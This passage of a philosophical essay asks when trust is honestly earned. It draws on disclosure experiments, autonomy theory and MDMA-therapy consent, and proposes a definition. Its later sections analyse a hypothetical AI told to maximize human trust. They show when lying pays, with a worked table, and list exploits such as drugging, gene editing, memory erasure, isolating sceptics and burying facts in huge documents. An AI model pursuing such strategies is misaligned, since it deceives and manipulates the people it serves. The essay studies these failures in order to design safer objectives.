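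Floor Kroese and colleagues reported in 2016 that snack shops in Dutch railway stations sold more healthy food after moving it next to the till, whether or not a sign explained the purpose of the move.

Defenders of nudges welcome such results, because an influence that works in the open seems more respectful than one that depends on secrecy. But an announced nudge may keep working because people agree with its purpose or because they don't care enough to resist. The bias it relies on may also persist even when people know about it, just as one line in an optical illusion still looks longer to someone who has measured both. The nudge's continued effect counts in its favour only if people agree with it after thinking about it.

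Researchers have most closely studied disclosure by advisers with a conflict of interest. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that virtually every policy against such conflicts relies on disclosure. For instance, Ben might tell Ana that he earns a commission on the fund he recommends.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar briefly from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, but others did if it was high.

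Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice by roughly $2.70 more than those who did not, which was too little to offset the extra $4, and they earned less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser may exaggerate because he expects the client to discount what he says, or because he feels that exaggerating is morally permissible once the client has been warned about his bias. Seeing unbiased advice beside the biased advice helped clients. Ana would therefore learn more from a second, unbiased adviser than from Ben telling her that he earns a commission.

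Disclosure can also make clients more compliant while reducing their trust. In experiments that Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Daylian Cain published in 2013, people chose between two dice lotteries, one clearly worse than the other. Before choosing, they heard from an adviser who gained if they picked the worse one. When the adviser disclosed this, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, and some also felt they ought to help him get his bonus. The pressure fell when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

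This is a serious problem for applying the disclosure test to real behaviour. Ana may keep her money with Ben after he admits to his commission because she is too embarrassed to withdraw it, even though she trusts him less. Anyone judging her trust would have to ask her in private, preferably when Ben's income no longer depended on her answer.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that some experiments find benefits from disclosure, and that feedback and sanctions might reduce its harm outside the laboratory. But they argue that the favourable experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. That is plausible, although Cain is defending his own earlier findings.

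Evidence from medicine is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment from drug companies to doctors, and companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors.

A false belief can survive disclosure as well. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones, then gave them made-up scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were fake, students who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. Similarly, Ana might learn that Ben's record is forged,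 discard it, and still have a vague sense that he is good with money.

### When the influence also changes the judge

Suppose Ben confesses to Ana, while the drug is still working, that he drugged the coffee. With a weak dose, she is furious and moves her money. With a stronger dose, she is uneasy but assumes he had a good reason. With the strongest, she is grateful to him for freeing her from suspicions she now finds foolish. Only the strongest dose passes the disclosure test, although it leaves her least able to protect herself.

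The test fails here because it relies on Ana's verdict as independent evidence about what Ben did. A strong enough influence changes the person giving the verdict, so Ben has in effect shaped both Ana's trust and the judgment she uses to assess it. Telling Ana more would not help, because she could know the drug's name, the dose and Ben's motives and still approve.

Baier partly foresaw this. She assumes that people have a normal degree of self-assertion and resent others who exploit their fear or ignorance. If they don't, she writes, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test". She was thinking of people whose circumstances had made them servile, but her warning also applies to someone whom a drug has made servile towards one man.

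Words can have this effect too. Mark may spend months telling Ana that her friends are jealous and that banks invent excuses to keep people's money. When a bank clerk warns her that Mark is a swindler, she takes the warning for one of those excuses and trusts him more. She has been told the relevant fact but rejects it because Mark has already changed whom she believes.

Waiting is the simplest remedy when the influence wears off. If Ana is still content, a month after the drug has left her body, with what Ben did, her approval counts for more than it did the next morning. It is not conclusive, because by then she may have defended him to her family and find it painful to admit a mistake. Waiting doesn't help if the drug's effect is permanent.

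Another remedy is to judge the trust by the standards Ana held before she drank the coffee. She would have objected that morning, so the trust fails the test, however grateful she is now. This gives the right answer in case D, but earlier standards are not always better than later ones. Before he took his antipsychotic, Daniel would have condemned any treatment that led him to trust his sister, because he thought she was poisoning him. Similarly, a man who despises foreigners might come to trust one after working beside him for five years, though he would earlier have seen that trust as weakness.

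It helps to ask whether the earlier person would have accepted the method, rather than the result. The prejudiced man might have agreed that five years of working together is a fair way to find out what someone is like, while denying that it would ever change his mind. Ana would never have agreed that a secret drug is a fair way to choose an adviser. This test doesn't settle Daniel's case, because he would have objected to the tablets too. A judge would have to go back to his views before he fell ill. If Mark has been writing to Ana for a year, it may be impossible to say when her standards stopped being her own.

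### Christman's and Mele's historical conditions

Philosophers who study autonomy face the same problem with desires and values. A person may wholeheartedly endorse a desire only because someone has interfered with her capacity to judge it. John Christman and Alfred Mele both concluded that whether an attitude is autonomous depends on its history.

Christman proposed in 1991 that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work he put less weight on resistance and asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how she came to have it.

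The self-reflection requirement is meant to stop a drugged Ana's approval from counting. But her unusually selective drug leaves her thinking as clearly as ever about everything except Ben. To show that it inhibits reflection, Christman would have to explain what is wrong with her thoughts about Ben. The obvious answer is that no evidence about him could change them. That seems correct, but it is Douglas's point about processes insensitive to reasons, and a judge who accepts it hardly needs to ask whether Ana would feel alienated.

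Mele's best-known example, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, involves two equally gifted philosophers. One works extremely hard because she has gradually come to value philosophy above almost everything else. The other prefers a more varied life, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her the first philosopher's values overnight. The next day she examines her new values and fully endorses them. The two women now hold and endorse the same values. If only the first holds them autonomously, as most people will feel, the difference must lie in how the two women came to hold them.

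Mele's explanation is, roughly, that someone does not hold a value autonomously if three things are true:

- she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life
- she is practically unable to give it up
- she did not arrange the bypassing herself

He adds an exception for people whose earlier values already supported the new one.

Mele's conditions fit the strongest version of Ben's drug very well, however grateful Ana is. They don't fit the forged record, which Ana read using her own capacities, or a drug whose effects she could overcome with some effort. These gaps are no criticism of Mele, who was explaining autonomy, not honesty between clients and advisers, but they mean a judge can't use his conditions as a complete test of earned trust.

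Harry Frankfurt rejected historical conditions of this kind. He held that what matters is whether people identify with the desires that move them, whatever caused those desires, because nobody chooses the forces that first shape their character. His objection is powerful if the question is whether the brainwashed philosopher is responsible for what she does next. It has less force against a historical test of earned trust, because whether trust was earned depends on how it came about, just as whether a watch was stolen depends on how its owner got it and can't be determined by inspecting the watch.

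If Ana is grateful, a judge could also test whether she can still reach the opposite conclusion. He might show her proof that Ben had carelessly lost another client's money. Her approval deserves some weight if she takes the proof as seriously as she would for any other adviser, but very little if she explains away both it and the next piece of evidence.

### Agreeing to the drug beforehand

In case E, Ben tells Ana what the drug does, and she judges whether to take it by her own standards before the drug can alter them. Mele's conditions allow this because she arranges the bypassing herself. If she understands the effects and is free to refuse, Ben does not deceive her, and she waives the rights over her body and mind that he violates in case D.

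Ben must also get Ana's consent honestly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. If Ben flatters Ana into taking the drug, or falsely tells her that all his clients take it, he manipulates her at an earlier stage, when he gets her consent.

Even valid consent does not make the resulting trust earned, because the drug gives Ana no evidence about Ben. She may have had a sensible reason for taking it, such as a past theft that left her unable to relax with any adviser. She would still be wise to choose Ben and decide how much to invest before taking the drug. If Ben waits until it takes effect and then suggests that she invest $50,000 instead of $5,000, her consent to the drug does not cover the increase.

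### MDMA-assisted therapy

Psychiatrists have tested a real treatment with some of these features. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) take MDMA in three sessions, usually with two therapists present, and have ordinary therapy before and after. The treatment partly aims to make a patient less afraid and more trusting of her therapists, so that she can talk about memories she normally avoids. Experiments with games and photographs have not clearly shown that MDMA increases trust in strangers, but patients in this treatment already know their therapists.

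The patient agrees to take the drug while she is sober, and the difficult question is how to treat what she says once it takes effect. Suppose a therapist offers to hold her. In this invented example, 90% of sober patients who want to be held say yes, and 10% of those who don't want it say yes out of politeness. A yes is therefore nine times as likely from a patient who wants to be held as from one who doesn't. On the drug, the figures rise to 98% and 80%, so a yes is only about 1.2 times as likely. A refusal is still good evidence that she doesn't want to be held, because on the drug 20% of patients who don't want it refuse, compared with only 2% of those who do.

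Therapists should therefore stop whenever a patient on the drug asks them to, but should not treat her agreement as permission for anything she had not accepted beforehand. This rule will sometimes deny a patient comfort she wants, but the alternative is to rely on her judgement when the treatment has made it least reliable.

In a reported case of abuse in Canada, a woman took part in an early trial in 2015 with a married couple as her therapists. Video of her drug sessions, which *New York* magazine published in 2022, shows them cuddling her and pinning her down while she was distressed. After those sessions she moved to the island where they lived and continued to see them. She later accused the husband of sexually assaulting her during that period. He admitted sexual contact but said she had consented. The trial's sponsor, the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS),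 publicly condemned the contact as unethical and barred the couple from its work. In 2024 the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers that used data from the trial site.

Professional rules forbid therapists to have sex with patients, even if the patients agree. One good reason is that therapy, even without drugs, shapes the trust that leads patients to agree. A patient's return visits and warm words about her therapist don't show that he has treated her well.

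In June 2024 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 9 to 2 against the treatment on its effectiveness and 10 to 1 against it on the balance of benefit and risk, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA rejects Lykos MDMA PTSD drug* (2024). The agency refused approval that August. In the refusal letter, which the FDA (2025) published a year later, the agency gave three main grounds:

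- The company had trained staff not to report "positive or favorable" effects as adverse events, although the protocol for one of the two main trials required them to record any medical occurrence. Inspectors also found unreported adverse events.
- The company had not shown that the benefit lasted beyond the 18-week assessment.
- About 40% of participants had taken MDMA before. They were likely to recognise the drug and expect it to help, and they were not typical of people with PTSD.

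The FDA did not include abuse of participants among these grounds, and "abuse" in the letter refers to misuse of the drug. The agency did acknowledge public comments about how staff had conducted the studies. It recommended that an independent auditor examine the records, including recordings of the treatment sessions, for unreported harm. It also asked for standard psychological and physical criteria for deciding when a patient is ready to go home.

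The ground about unreported positive effects is directly relevant to consent. Psychedelic Alpha, a news service that follows the industry, quotes the company as admitting that its two main trials made "no direct assessment of the prosocial or other subjective effects" relevant to non-medical use. The trials therefore did not measure how much more trusting MDMA might make patients, or for how long. A patient can agree to feel more trusting, but nobody can tell her whether to postpone important decisions for a day or a month.

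A patient who has used MDMA before might have some idea of what she is consenting to. The FDA had good scientific reasons to want fewer such participants, since they could bias the results, but they had the best idea of what they were agreeing to. The participants who best suit a trial are therefore somewhat different from those who can give the best-informed consent.

Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain that 'the FDA Moved the Goalposts'* (2025) presents the views of the treatment's supporters, who dispute the refusal. Rick Doblin, who founded MAPS, maintains that the trials reported harms accurately but accepts that they did not collect data on positive effects.

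The company, now named Resilient Pharmaceuticals, has reportedly resubmitted its application without a new phase 3 trial, the large final-stage trial that regulators normally expect. The FDA had called a new trial the most efficient way to answer its objections. MAPS (2026), which no longer has an active role in the company's drug development, welcomed the report of the resubmission in August 2026. In September, Euronews reported that New Zealand had approved MDMA for PTSD (*New Zealand approves party-drug MDMA for treating patients with PTSD*, 2026). The US decision was apparently still pending in early November, when Psychedelics Today's *The Problems We Will Be Lucky to Have* (2026) described approval of psychedelic therapy as close.

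### Courtship

People also accept some influences without formal consent. In a 2005 article in *Ethics*, Sarah Buss used courtship to question the idea that manipulation and deception are wrong because they violate autonomy. People who want someone to fall in love with them hide their faults, try to seem a little mysterious and choose the right music. Much of this works because the other person doesn't examine it closely, and many people would be sorry to give up this kind of courtship. Buss argues that someone who values her autonomy need not object to falling in love this way.

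She seems right that reasonable people can welcome influences other than arguments. Courtship is also partly like a game in which both players know feints are allowed. If Ana's husband told her after ten years that he had waited two days to answer her first message so he wouldn't look too keen, she would probably be amused.

But accepting courtship in general doesn't mean accepting everything people do in its name. Ana expects a suitor to hide his temper on the first evening, but she doesn't expect him to hide a wife. She also doesn't agree to Mark's invented profession just by joining a dating site where everybody exaggerates a little. What people accept depends on the customs they know, and a newcomer may not know them. Someone who relies on those customs to excuse a trick should at least have reason to think the other person shares them.

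Love also affects how people judge the courtship that led to it. Ana now judges hers as someone who loves her husband, but her amusement after ten years is still better evidence than her gratitude to Ben on the strongest dose. She has also seen her husband ill, short of money and in the wrong, and could have left if he had treated her badly. If Mark's victim still loved him after ten years without meeting him, her forgiveness would be based on little more than his messages.

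## Writing a definition of trust that excludes manipulation

Someone who defines honestly won trust must decide in advance what counts, whereas a judge who doubts a victim's forgiveness can keep asking her questions. Other people will then apply the definition to cases the writer never considered, and some of them will have a motive to look for gaps.

In one thought experiment about artificial intelligence, engineers build a machine far more capable than any person and give it the single goal of maximizing the total trust that human adults place in it over time. The idea was proposed in the hope that such a machine might find honesty the best strategy. Trust usually grows slowly, and one exposed lie can destroy it. A human swindler can accept that risk because he needs his victim's trust only until the money transfer clears. A machine whose goal is trust itself would need it indefinitely,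 so it would have to keep every lie hidden for just as long.

We can use invented numbers to see when this argument works. Suppose an honest machine wins 60 units of trust every year, while a deceptive one wins 90 a year until people uncover its lies and nothing afterwards. Let *w* be the weight the machine gives to each year's trust relative to the year before, and *d* the chance each year that people uncover the lies. Honesty is then worth a total of 60/(1 − *w*), and deception is worth 90/(1 − *w*(1 − *d*)).

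| Weight on the future (*w*) | Yearly chance of exposure (*d*) | Honesty | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 1,200 | 621 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 120 | 164 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 1,200 | 1,513 |

Honesty is the better strategy only if the machine cares about the distant future and is not too good at lying. With a weight of 0.95 on the future, deception becomes the better strategy once the yearly chance of exposure falls below about 2.6%. The bottom row of the table is the worrying one because the proposers accepted that a more intelligent machine would lie better.

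Critics also doubted that exposure hurts a liar so much, because people often keep supporting a leader after catching him in a lie. The proposers replied that these followers trust the leader to serve their side and never trusted him to tell the truth. That is plausible, but it suggests that a machine could lie freely and still keep the trust that affected its score.

Other objections concerned methods besides lying. The machine could drug people, alter their genes so that they resembled people with Williams syndrome, erase their memories of any lie they uncovered, or isolate those who still had doubts. If its score were an average, it could raise the score by getting rid of sceptics. The proposers had chosen a total, which gives the machine a reason to keep people alive but also to increase their number.

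To rule out drug-induced trust, they restricted the definition to trust from clear-minded adults who could make rational, informed decisions free of drugs and psychological pressure. They did not claim to have worked this out in detail.

### Whether induced trust is trust at all

Calling Ana's trust "fake" could mean that she doesn't trust Ben at all, or that she does trust him but something is wrong with her trust. In the first sense, her trust is like a forged banknote, which isn't money even if it buys groceries for years, because whether it is money depends on who issued it. In the second, it is like a false belief, which is still a belief and which people act on as they would a true one.

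Trust won with a forged record is still trust, just as a false belief is still a belief. If Ben wins Ana over with forged figures and then steals her savings, she will rightly feel betrayed. If forgery could not produce trust, Ben would have had none to betray. Madoff likewise abused his clients' trust, even though he had won it with false records.

The drug is harder to classify, because trust may require a particular kind of reason. The philosopher Richard Holton discussed a drama-class exercise in which someone stands in a circle of people, closes her eyes and falls backwards, relying on the others to catch her. Just before she falls, she seems to decide whether to trust them. Holton argued in 1994 that she can decide to trust them without believing that they will catch her, perhaps because she wants the group to work well together.

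Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, thinks this describes something less than full trust. In her example, two people agree to meet for dinner. One later hears that the other's friends are holding a celebration at the same time, and she doubts he will come, but she goes to the restaurant anyway. When he arrives and hears the story, he may be more hurt by her doubt than impressed that she came. Hieronymi concludes that people trust someone to do a thing only as far as they believe he will do it, and that this belief must rest on reasons to think him trustworthy. That trust would be useful, or good for a friendship, can be a reason to fall backwards or turn up for dinner, but not a reason to believe anything about the other person.

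In case E, Ana has a reason of this unsuitable kind. She takes the drug because she wants to be able to relax with an adviser, which is no evidence about Ben. Hieronymi allows that people might cause themselves to believe something by an effective method, but she thinks the result would be unstable. A rational person who sees that her belief came from a process unconnected to its truth will drop it. Ana remembers taking the drug, so her trust can survive that memory only while the drug keeps working. In case D she has no such memory, and will probably attribute her trust to something she thinks she noticed about Ben, such as his steady look.

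On Hieronymi's account, then, a drug that gave Ana confidence without any reasons would not quite make her trust Ben, while one that made her see imaginary merits in him might. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a less demanding account. He describes trust as relying on something without stopping to question it, and he applies this to climbing ropes as well as people. By that standard, even the first drug would make Ana trust Ben.

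A definition that depended on this dispute would be hard to use, because two drugged clients might behave identically and a judge would have to find out which of them had made up reasons for her confidence.

### Trust or earned trust

One could still define "trust" to include only trust that is won honestly. This definition would be safe by default, because a company that promised to increase its customers' trust, or a machine given that goal, could not count trust that came from drugs or forgery.

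If a definition counted only trust earned with evidence, it would exclude manipulation, but people could no longer say that swindlers gain their victims' trust. If Ben were swindling Ana, her sister could not warn her that she trusts the wrong man. The sister would have to say that Ana doesn't really trust Ben, which Ana would sincerely deny. The definition would also exclude a small child's trust in its mother, because the mother hasn't earned it with evidence. And researchers could not use a survey to measure trust without first investigating how each person came to give her answer.

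It seems better to keep the ordinary, broad meaning of "trust" and exclude manipulation in the definition of "earned trust". People who set targets or write rules can then use the narrower term. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) make a similar choice for trust in machines in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They treat trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system, so either can exist without the other, and they call trust of the right kind "warranted".

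A target that mentioned only trust would be risky for existing machines. Manzini et al. (2024) warn that people's trust in AI assistants may not match the assistants' abilities or goals, and that designers may exploit users' vulnerabilities, for instance by making an assistant seem human. Such a design could increase trust without improving the assistant.

### A list of banned means

The simplest definition of earned trust is a list of excluded methods: *trust is earned if nobody produced it by drugs, hypnosis, threats or lies.* People can see clearly from the list what they may not do, and an investigator can check the items one by one. The definition also gives the expected answers in cases A to E, though mainly because whoever wrote it had those cases in mind.

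A list of manipulative methods leaves out any that people think of later. The list above doesn't mention altering people's genes, erasing their memories or holding a magnet over a sleeping woman's head. The writer can add these, but will usually learn of a new method only after someone has used it. Adding "or any other manipulation" would cover new methods in advance, but the writer would then have to define manipulation, which the list was meant to avoid.

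Lists also exclude too much. Daniel could not have trusted his sister again without an antipsychotic, so under a ban on drugs his trust would not count as earned, even though she earned it through her patience. A ban on only secret drugs would not exclude case E. A ban on lies has a similar problem. If Ben shows Ana a genuine record and also lies about liking her curtains, the lie probably contributes very little to her trust, and it would be absurd to say that it cancels the record.

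### A clear-headed truster

The proposal for a trust-maximising machine defines trust by the state of the person instead of the method used to gain it. *Trust counts only if the person who trusts is a clear-minded adult, free of drugs and psychological pressure.* This excludes trust produced by any drug that clouds the mind, including drugs nobody has invented yet. It also excludes cases D and E.

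The definition does not exclude the forgery, because Ana is sober, competent and in no hurry when she reads the false figures. She does not know that the record is forged, but the requirement that her decision be informed is too broad to settle the case, because people who trust are always uninformed about something. If Ana knew everything about Ben, she would have no need to trust him. The definition would have to specify which kinds of ignorance matter, and the obvious answer is ignorance that somebody dishonestly caused. It would then depend mainly on honesty and very little on clear-headedness.

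The definition also excludes people whose trust may be sound, such as Daniel, who is on medication, or a sixteen-year-old who has excellent evidence that her swimming coach is competent. It excludes someone choosing a surgeon after an accident because she is under severe psychological pressure, even though the surgeon did not cause that pressure and may have given her good reason to trust him.

Timing is also a problem. Suppose Ben's drug makes Ana hand over her savings and praise him to her friends on Monday, then wears off by Thursday. On Friday she is clear-headed, and she infers from her own behaviour that she must have had good grounds to trust him. If the definition applies to her state on Friday, her trust counts. A machine with access to the date on which people would test her could time its interference to wear off beforehand.

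### Trust caused by trustworthiness

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI system warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. They require people to specify what they are trusting the system to do, such as predict correctly or treat applicants fairly, because a system may be reliable at one and not the other. Adapted to Ben, the definition would be: *Trust is earned if the other person's trustworthiness in the matter caused it.*

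Their example is a program with an attractive screen design. Companies with large budgets tend to build programs that both work better and look better, so an attractive design is weak evidence of a good program. But if a user trusts the program only because of how it looks, she would trust it just as much if its engineers secretly made its predictions worse. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the predictions are excellent. Trust in the honest Ben who forges his record is unwarranted for the same reason.

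This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how far people trust a system, make the system better or worse without telling them, and then measure their trust again. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

One can turn the idea into a number by comparing how often people trust trustworthy parties with how often they trust untrustworthy ones:

sensitivity = P(trust | trustworthy) − P(trust | untrustworthy)

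A score of 1 means people trust everyone who is trustworthy and nobody who isn't, and a score of 0 means trustworthiness makes no difference to whom they trust. Suppose clients trust every adviser who shows an impressive record, and the shares of honest advisers and thieves who have such records are the same as in the earlier example of cheap forgery. Suppose also that the drug works on 95% of clients, whoever gives it to them.

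| How advisers win trust | Trustworthy advisers whom clients trust | Untrustworthy advisers whom clients trust | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record that is hard to fake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A record that many thieves fake | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The drug | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The score can also be negative. If mainly thieves flatter their clients, so that flattery wins trust for 30% of honest advisers and 70% of thieves, its sensitivity is −0.4, and clients would do better to choose at random. The score describes a way of winning trust and does not depend on how common thieves are. The chance that a particular adviser is honest does depend on this, so a client would still need to know how common thieves are to judge her risk.

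*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) sets out several ways trust can fit a machine, as distinguished by the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See. Calibration is how well trust matches what the machine can do, and resolution is how much trust changes when those abilities change. The sensitivity score is close to a measure of resolution. If 60% of advisers are honest, a client who gives every adviser a 60% chance of being honest is well calibrated, but she can't tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones, so her sensitivity is 0.

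The score fails if only honest people use the drug. Suppose a regulator supplies it only to advisers it has found to be trustworthy, and clients trust nobody without it. Clients then trust 95% of trustworthy advisers and no untrustworthy ones. The drug's sensitivity is therefore 0.95, higher than that of the best genuine record, even though no client has seen any evidence about her adviser.

Jacovi and colleagues have an answer because they distinguish causes from correlations. If Ben were dishonest but the coffee were still drugged, Ana would trust him just as much, so his honesty did not cause her trust. The same reasoning showed the problem with the attractive screen.

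The answer works as long as a dishonest Ben could keep the drug. But suppose an inspector always confiscates it as soon as an adviser becomes dishonest. Ana's trust then depends on Ben's honesty, because a dishonest Ben would have nothing to put in her coffee. His trustworthiness is a cause of her trust, but through the drug rather than through anything she has learned about him.

Ana's money is safe under this system, perhaps safer than under any other, and her trust in Ben is deserved. But she hasn't judged Ben herself. The inspector has judged him for her without her knowledge, and she would have no way of noticing if the inspector made a mistake. A causal definition therefore has to specify how trustworthiness leads to trust, as well as that it does.

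The definition is also hard to apply to people. Engineers can handicap a program for a week to see whether trust in it falls, but nobody can run the same test on Ana's trust by making Ben dishonest. A judge would have to compare different advisers instead, which would make it hard to tell cause from correlation.

### Endorsement under semi-ideal conditions

A fourth approach compares Ana's trust with what she would think if she knew more. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes such a standard for statements by AI systems. A person is in "semi-ideal" conditions on a question if she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, for example on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it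 does the same to her choices.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that Ben is honest, but would endorse 70% if she had seen everything and thought it over. A statement that moves her to 68% is not deceptive, because it brings her closer to the belief she would endorse. A statement that moves her to 95% is deceptive even though it pushes her in the right direction, because it leaves her 25 points from that belief when she started 10 points away.

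The standard can be applied without knowing what the speaker intended, which matters for machines because philosophers dispute whether they have intentions. It also covers open manipulation and true statements that mislead. For example, if the adviser with 1,024 small funds advertises only the luckiest, but a public register lists the others, Ana would think much less of him after reading it.

Tarsney also wants to prevent machines from deceiving people for their own good. A machine that exaggerated the short-term benefits of exercise might make people healthier, but by his standard it would still be deceptive if they would reject the exaggeration on reflection. The standard depends on what people themselves would endorse, regardless of what a regulator thinks they ought to believe.

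For trust, the definition would be that *trust is earned if the person would endorse it in semi-ideal conditions*. Tarsney wrote about statements and need not accept this extension to drugs, which has a serious flaw. Suppose Ben is honest and has an excellent public record that Ana has never seen. He drugs her coffee, and her trust rises to exactly the level she would endorse if she read the record. Judged by the result, Ben did her no wrong by drugging her. Tarsney deliberately looks at results rather than process, which is reasonable for someone worried about the harm that machines might do, but whether Ben earned Ana's trust depends on how he got it.

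Semi-ideal conditions also don't require sobriety. Tarsney doesn't assume that a person in them reasons well, because that would require agreement on what good reasoning is. A drugged Ana could read every document, think for a month and still endorse her trust, so a judge would have to apply the test to Ana as she was before the coffee. Public information wouldn't reveal a private plan to steal. If the dishonest Ben has a genuine record, even a sober Ana with all the public information might endorse trusting him, and he would then pass the test in case D as well as in case A.

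Tarsney would measure all this by comparing people's beliefs before they hear from a machine, their beliefs afterwards, and those they endorse after something close to full study. He estimates that assessing even one AI system this way would take thousands of hours of human work. The comparison is more realistic with one client and one adviser. A judge could give Ana the documents and a month to read them, and her answer would be useful evidence even if it didn't settle how she came to trust Ben.

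### The truster's own response to honest evidence

The fifth definition specifies the process directly. *Trust is earned if the person formed it by her own response to honest evidence of the other's trustworthiness.* This excludes trust based on the forged record, which is not honest evidence, and trust based on Ben's gifts and praise, which are hardly evidence at all. It also excludes trust produced by the drug, which gives Ana nothing to respond to. This is true even if she agreed to take the drug, and even if a perfect inspector reserves it for honest advisers.

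The definition also classifies Daniel's case correctly, since the antipsychotic only restored his ability to weigh the evidence about his sister. A definition that ruled out drugs or required him to be unmedicated would have classified it incorrectly.

Hieronymi's account raises a difficulty about evidence. She points out that someone who treats a friend's word merely as a reliable indicator of the truth is treating the friend "like a good thermometer". If the friend were wrong, the listener would be disappointed but not betrayed. Similarly, if Ana only calculates from Ben's figures that he is unlikely to steal, she may be relying on him without trusting him. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that reasons to think someone trustworthy support a background assumption about him, and that the person who trusts him then counts on him to be moved by her reliance on him. The definition can accommodate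 this as long as it requires evidence to support trust without requiring trust to be a calculation.

To count as honest, a source must not forge anything or leave out facts that it knows would change her mind. This rules out the adviser who hides his 1,023 other funds. It also rules out the dishonest Ben if he uses his genuine record as a lure, but not if an independent auditor sends the record without his involvement. Many cases will fall between these two, such as when Ben asks the auditor to send it.

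Trust often has several causes. Suppose Ana reads Ben's genuine record and also drinks the drugged coffee, and either would have been enough to make her trust him. Her trust seems to meet the definition, since she responded to honest evidence. But she would have trusted Ben just as much if his record had been terrible, and she can no longer change her mind about him. The definition should therefore use the idea behind the sensitivity score and also require that sufficiently bad evidence would have prevented the trust or would still end it.

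"Sufficiently" matters because trust resists evidence to some extent. A good friend does not drop someone at the first rumour, and a definition that required this would exclude most friendships. The definition should exclude only trust that no evidence could weaken.

### The verdicts on Ana's trust

The table shows whether Ana's trust is earned in each case under each definition. It assumes that Ben is trustworthy with her savings, since the definitions differ most when she comes to no harm. The right answers are yes in case A and no in the others, based on the meaning of "earned" used from the start.

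| Definition | A: genuine record | B: forged record | C: gifts, praise, false deadline | D: secret drug | E: agreed drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No banned means | Yes | No | No, because of the false deadline | No | No, unless the list bans only secret drugs |
| Clear-headed truster | Yes | Yes | Doubtful; the hurry may count as pressure | No | No |
| Caused by trustworthiness | Yes | No | No | No, unless only trustworthy people can use the drug | Same as D |
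| Endorsed in semi-ideal conditions | Yes | Probably not, once she learns of the forgery | Yes, if his public record is good | Yes, if his public record is good | Yes, if his public record is good |
| Own response to honest evidence | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only the last definition gives the right answer in every case without an exception or a condition. Adding the requirement that bad evidence could change Ana's mind covers the mixed cases, and one further requirement deals with people who tamper with her judgement or cut her off from evidence. The best combined wording is probably this:

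> A person's trust in someone, in a particular matter, is **earned** if:
>
> - she formed it by her own response to evidence of his competence and commitment in that matter
> - whoever supplied the evidence did so honestly, without inventing facts or hiding any that they knew would change her mind
> - strong enough evidence against him would have prevented her trust, and would still end it
> - nobody has weakened her ability to judge him, or cut her off from evidence about him, in order to win or keep her trust

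The last requirement would rule out Mark, who turned his victim against her friends, even if everything he told her about himself had been true. It would also rule out erasing someone's memory of a lie. It would not rule out a drug that improves a person's judgement, or a friend who persuades her to stop reading malicious gossip for the sake of her health.

Someone with no record can still earn trust under this wording. Ben could tell Ana that he is new, explain his methods and offer to manage $1,000 for a year while an independent accountant checks the results. He would gain less trust this way than by forging a record, and more slowly.

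Trust can fall outside the definition without being manipulated. Ana's trust in case E is unearned, and so is a child's trust in its mother, but neither has to involve any wrongdoing. A machine rewarded for earned trust would get no credit for either.

### What an optimiser could still exploit

A definition of trust that is good enough for a judge may be unsafe as a target for an optimiser, whether a machine or a sales department. Most cases that come before a judge will resemble ones the definition's author had in mind, but an optimiser searches for cases that the definition misclassifies.

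The definition rules out weakening Ana's ability to judge, but it sets no minimum for how good that ability must be. The trust-maximising machine could seek out the most credulous people. If it could alter embryos, it could produce adults who had never been able to doubt anyone who sounded friendly. Nobody would have weakened their judgement in the ordinary sense, since it was never any better. The rule that strong evidence must be able to end their trust would still exclude the most extreme cases, but not people who were much easier to convince than anyone is today. One could compare their judgement with what it would have been without the machine's interference, but after two generations nobody would know what that was.

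Honest evidence can also be overwhelming. Ben could send Ana 4,000 pages of accurate accounts, with the one worrying figure on page 3,212. He would not have invented or literally hidden anything. A stricter rule might require him to put the most important facts where she will see them, but someone would have to decide which facts those are, and a clever adviser could dispute the choice.

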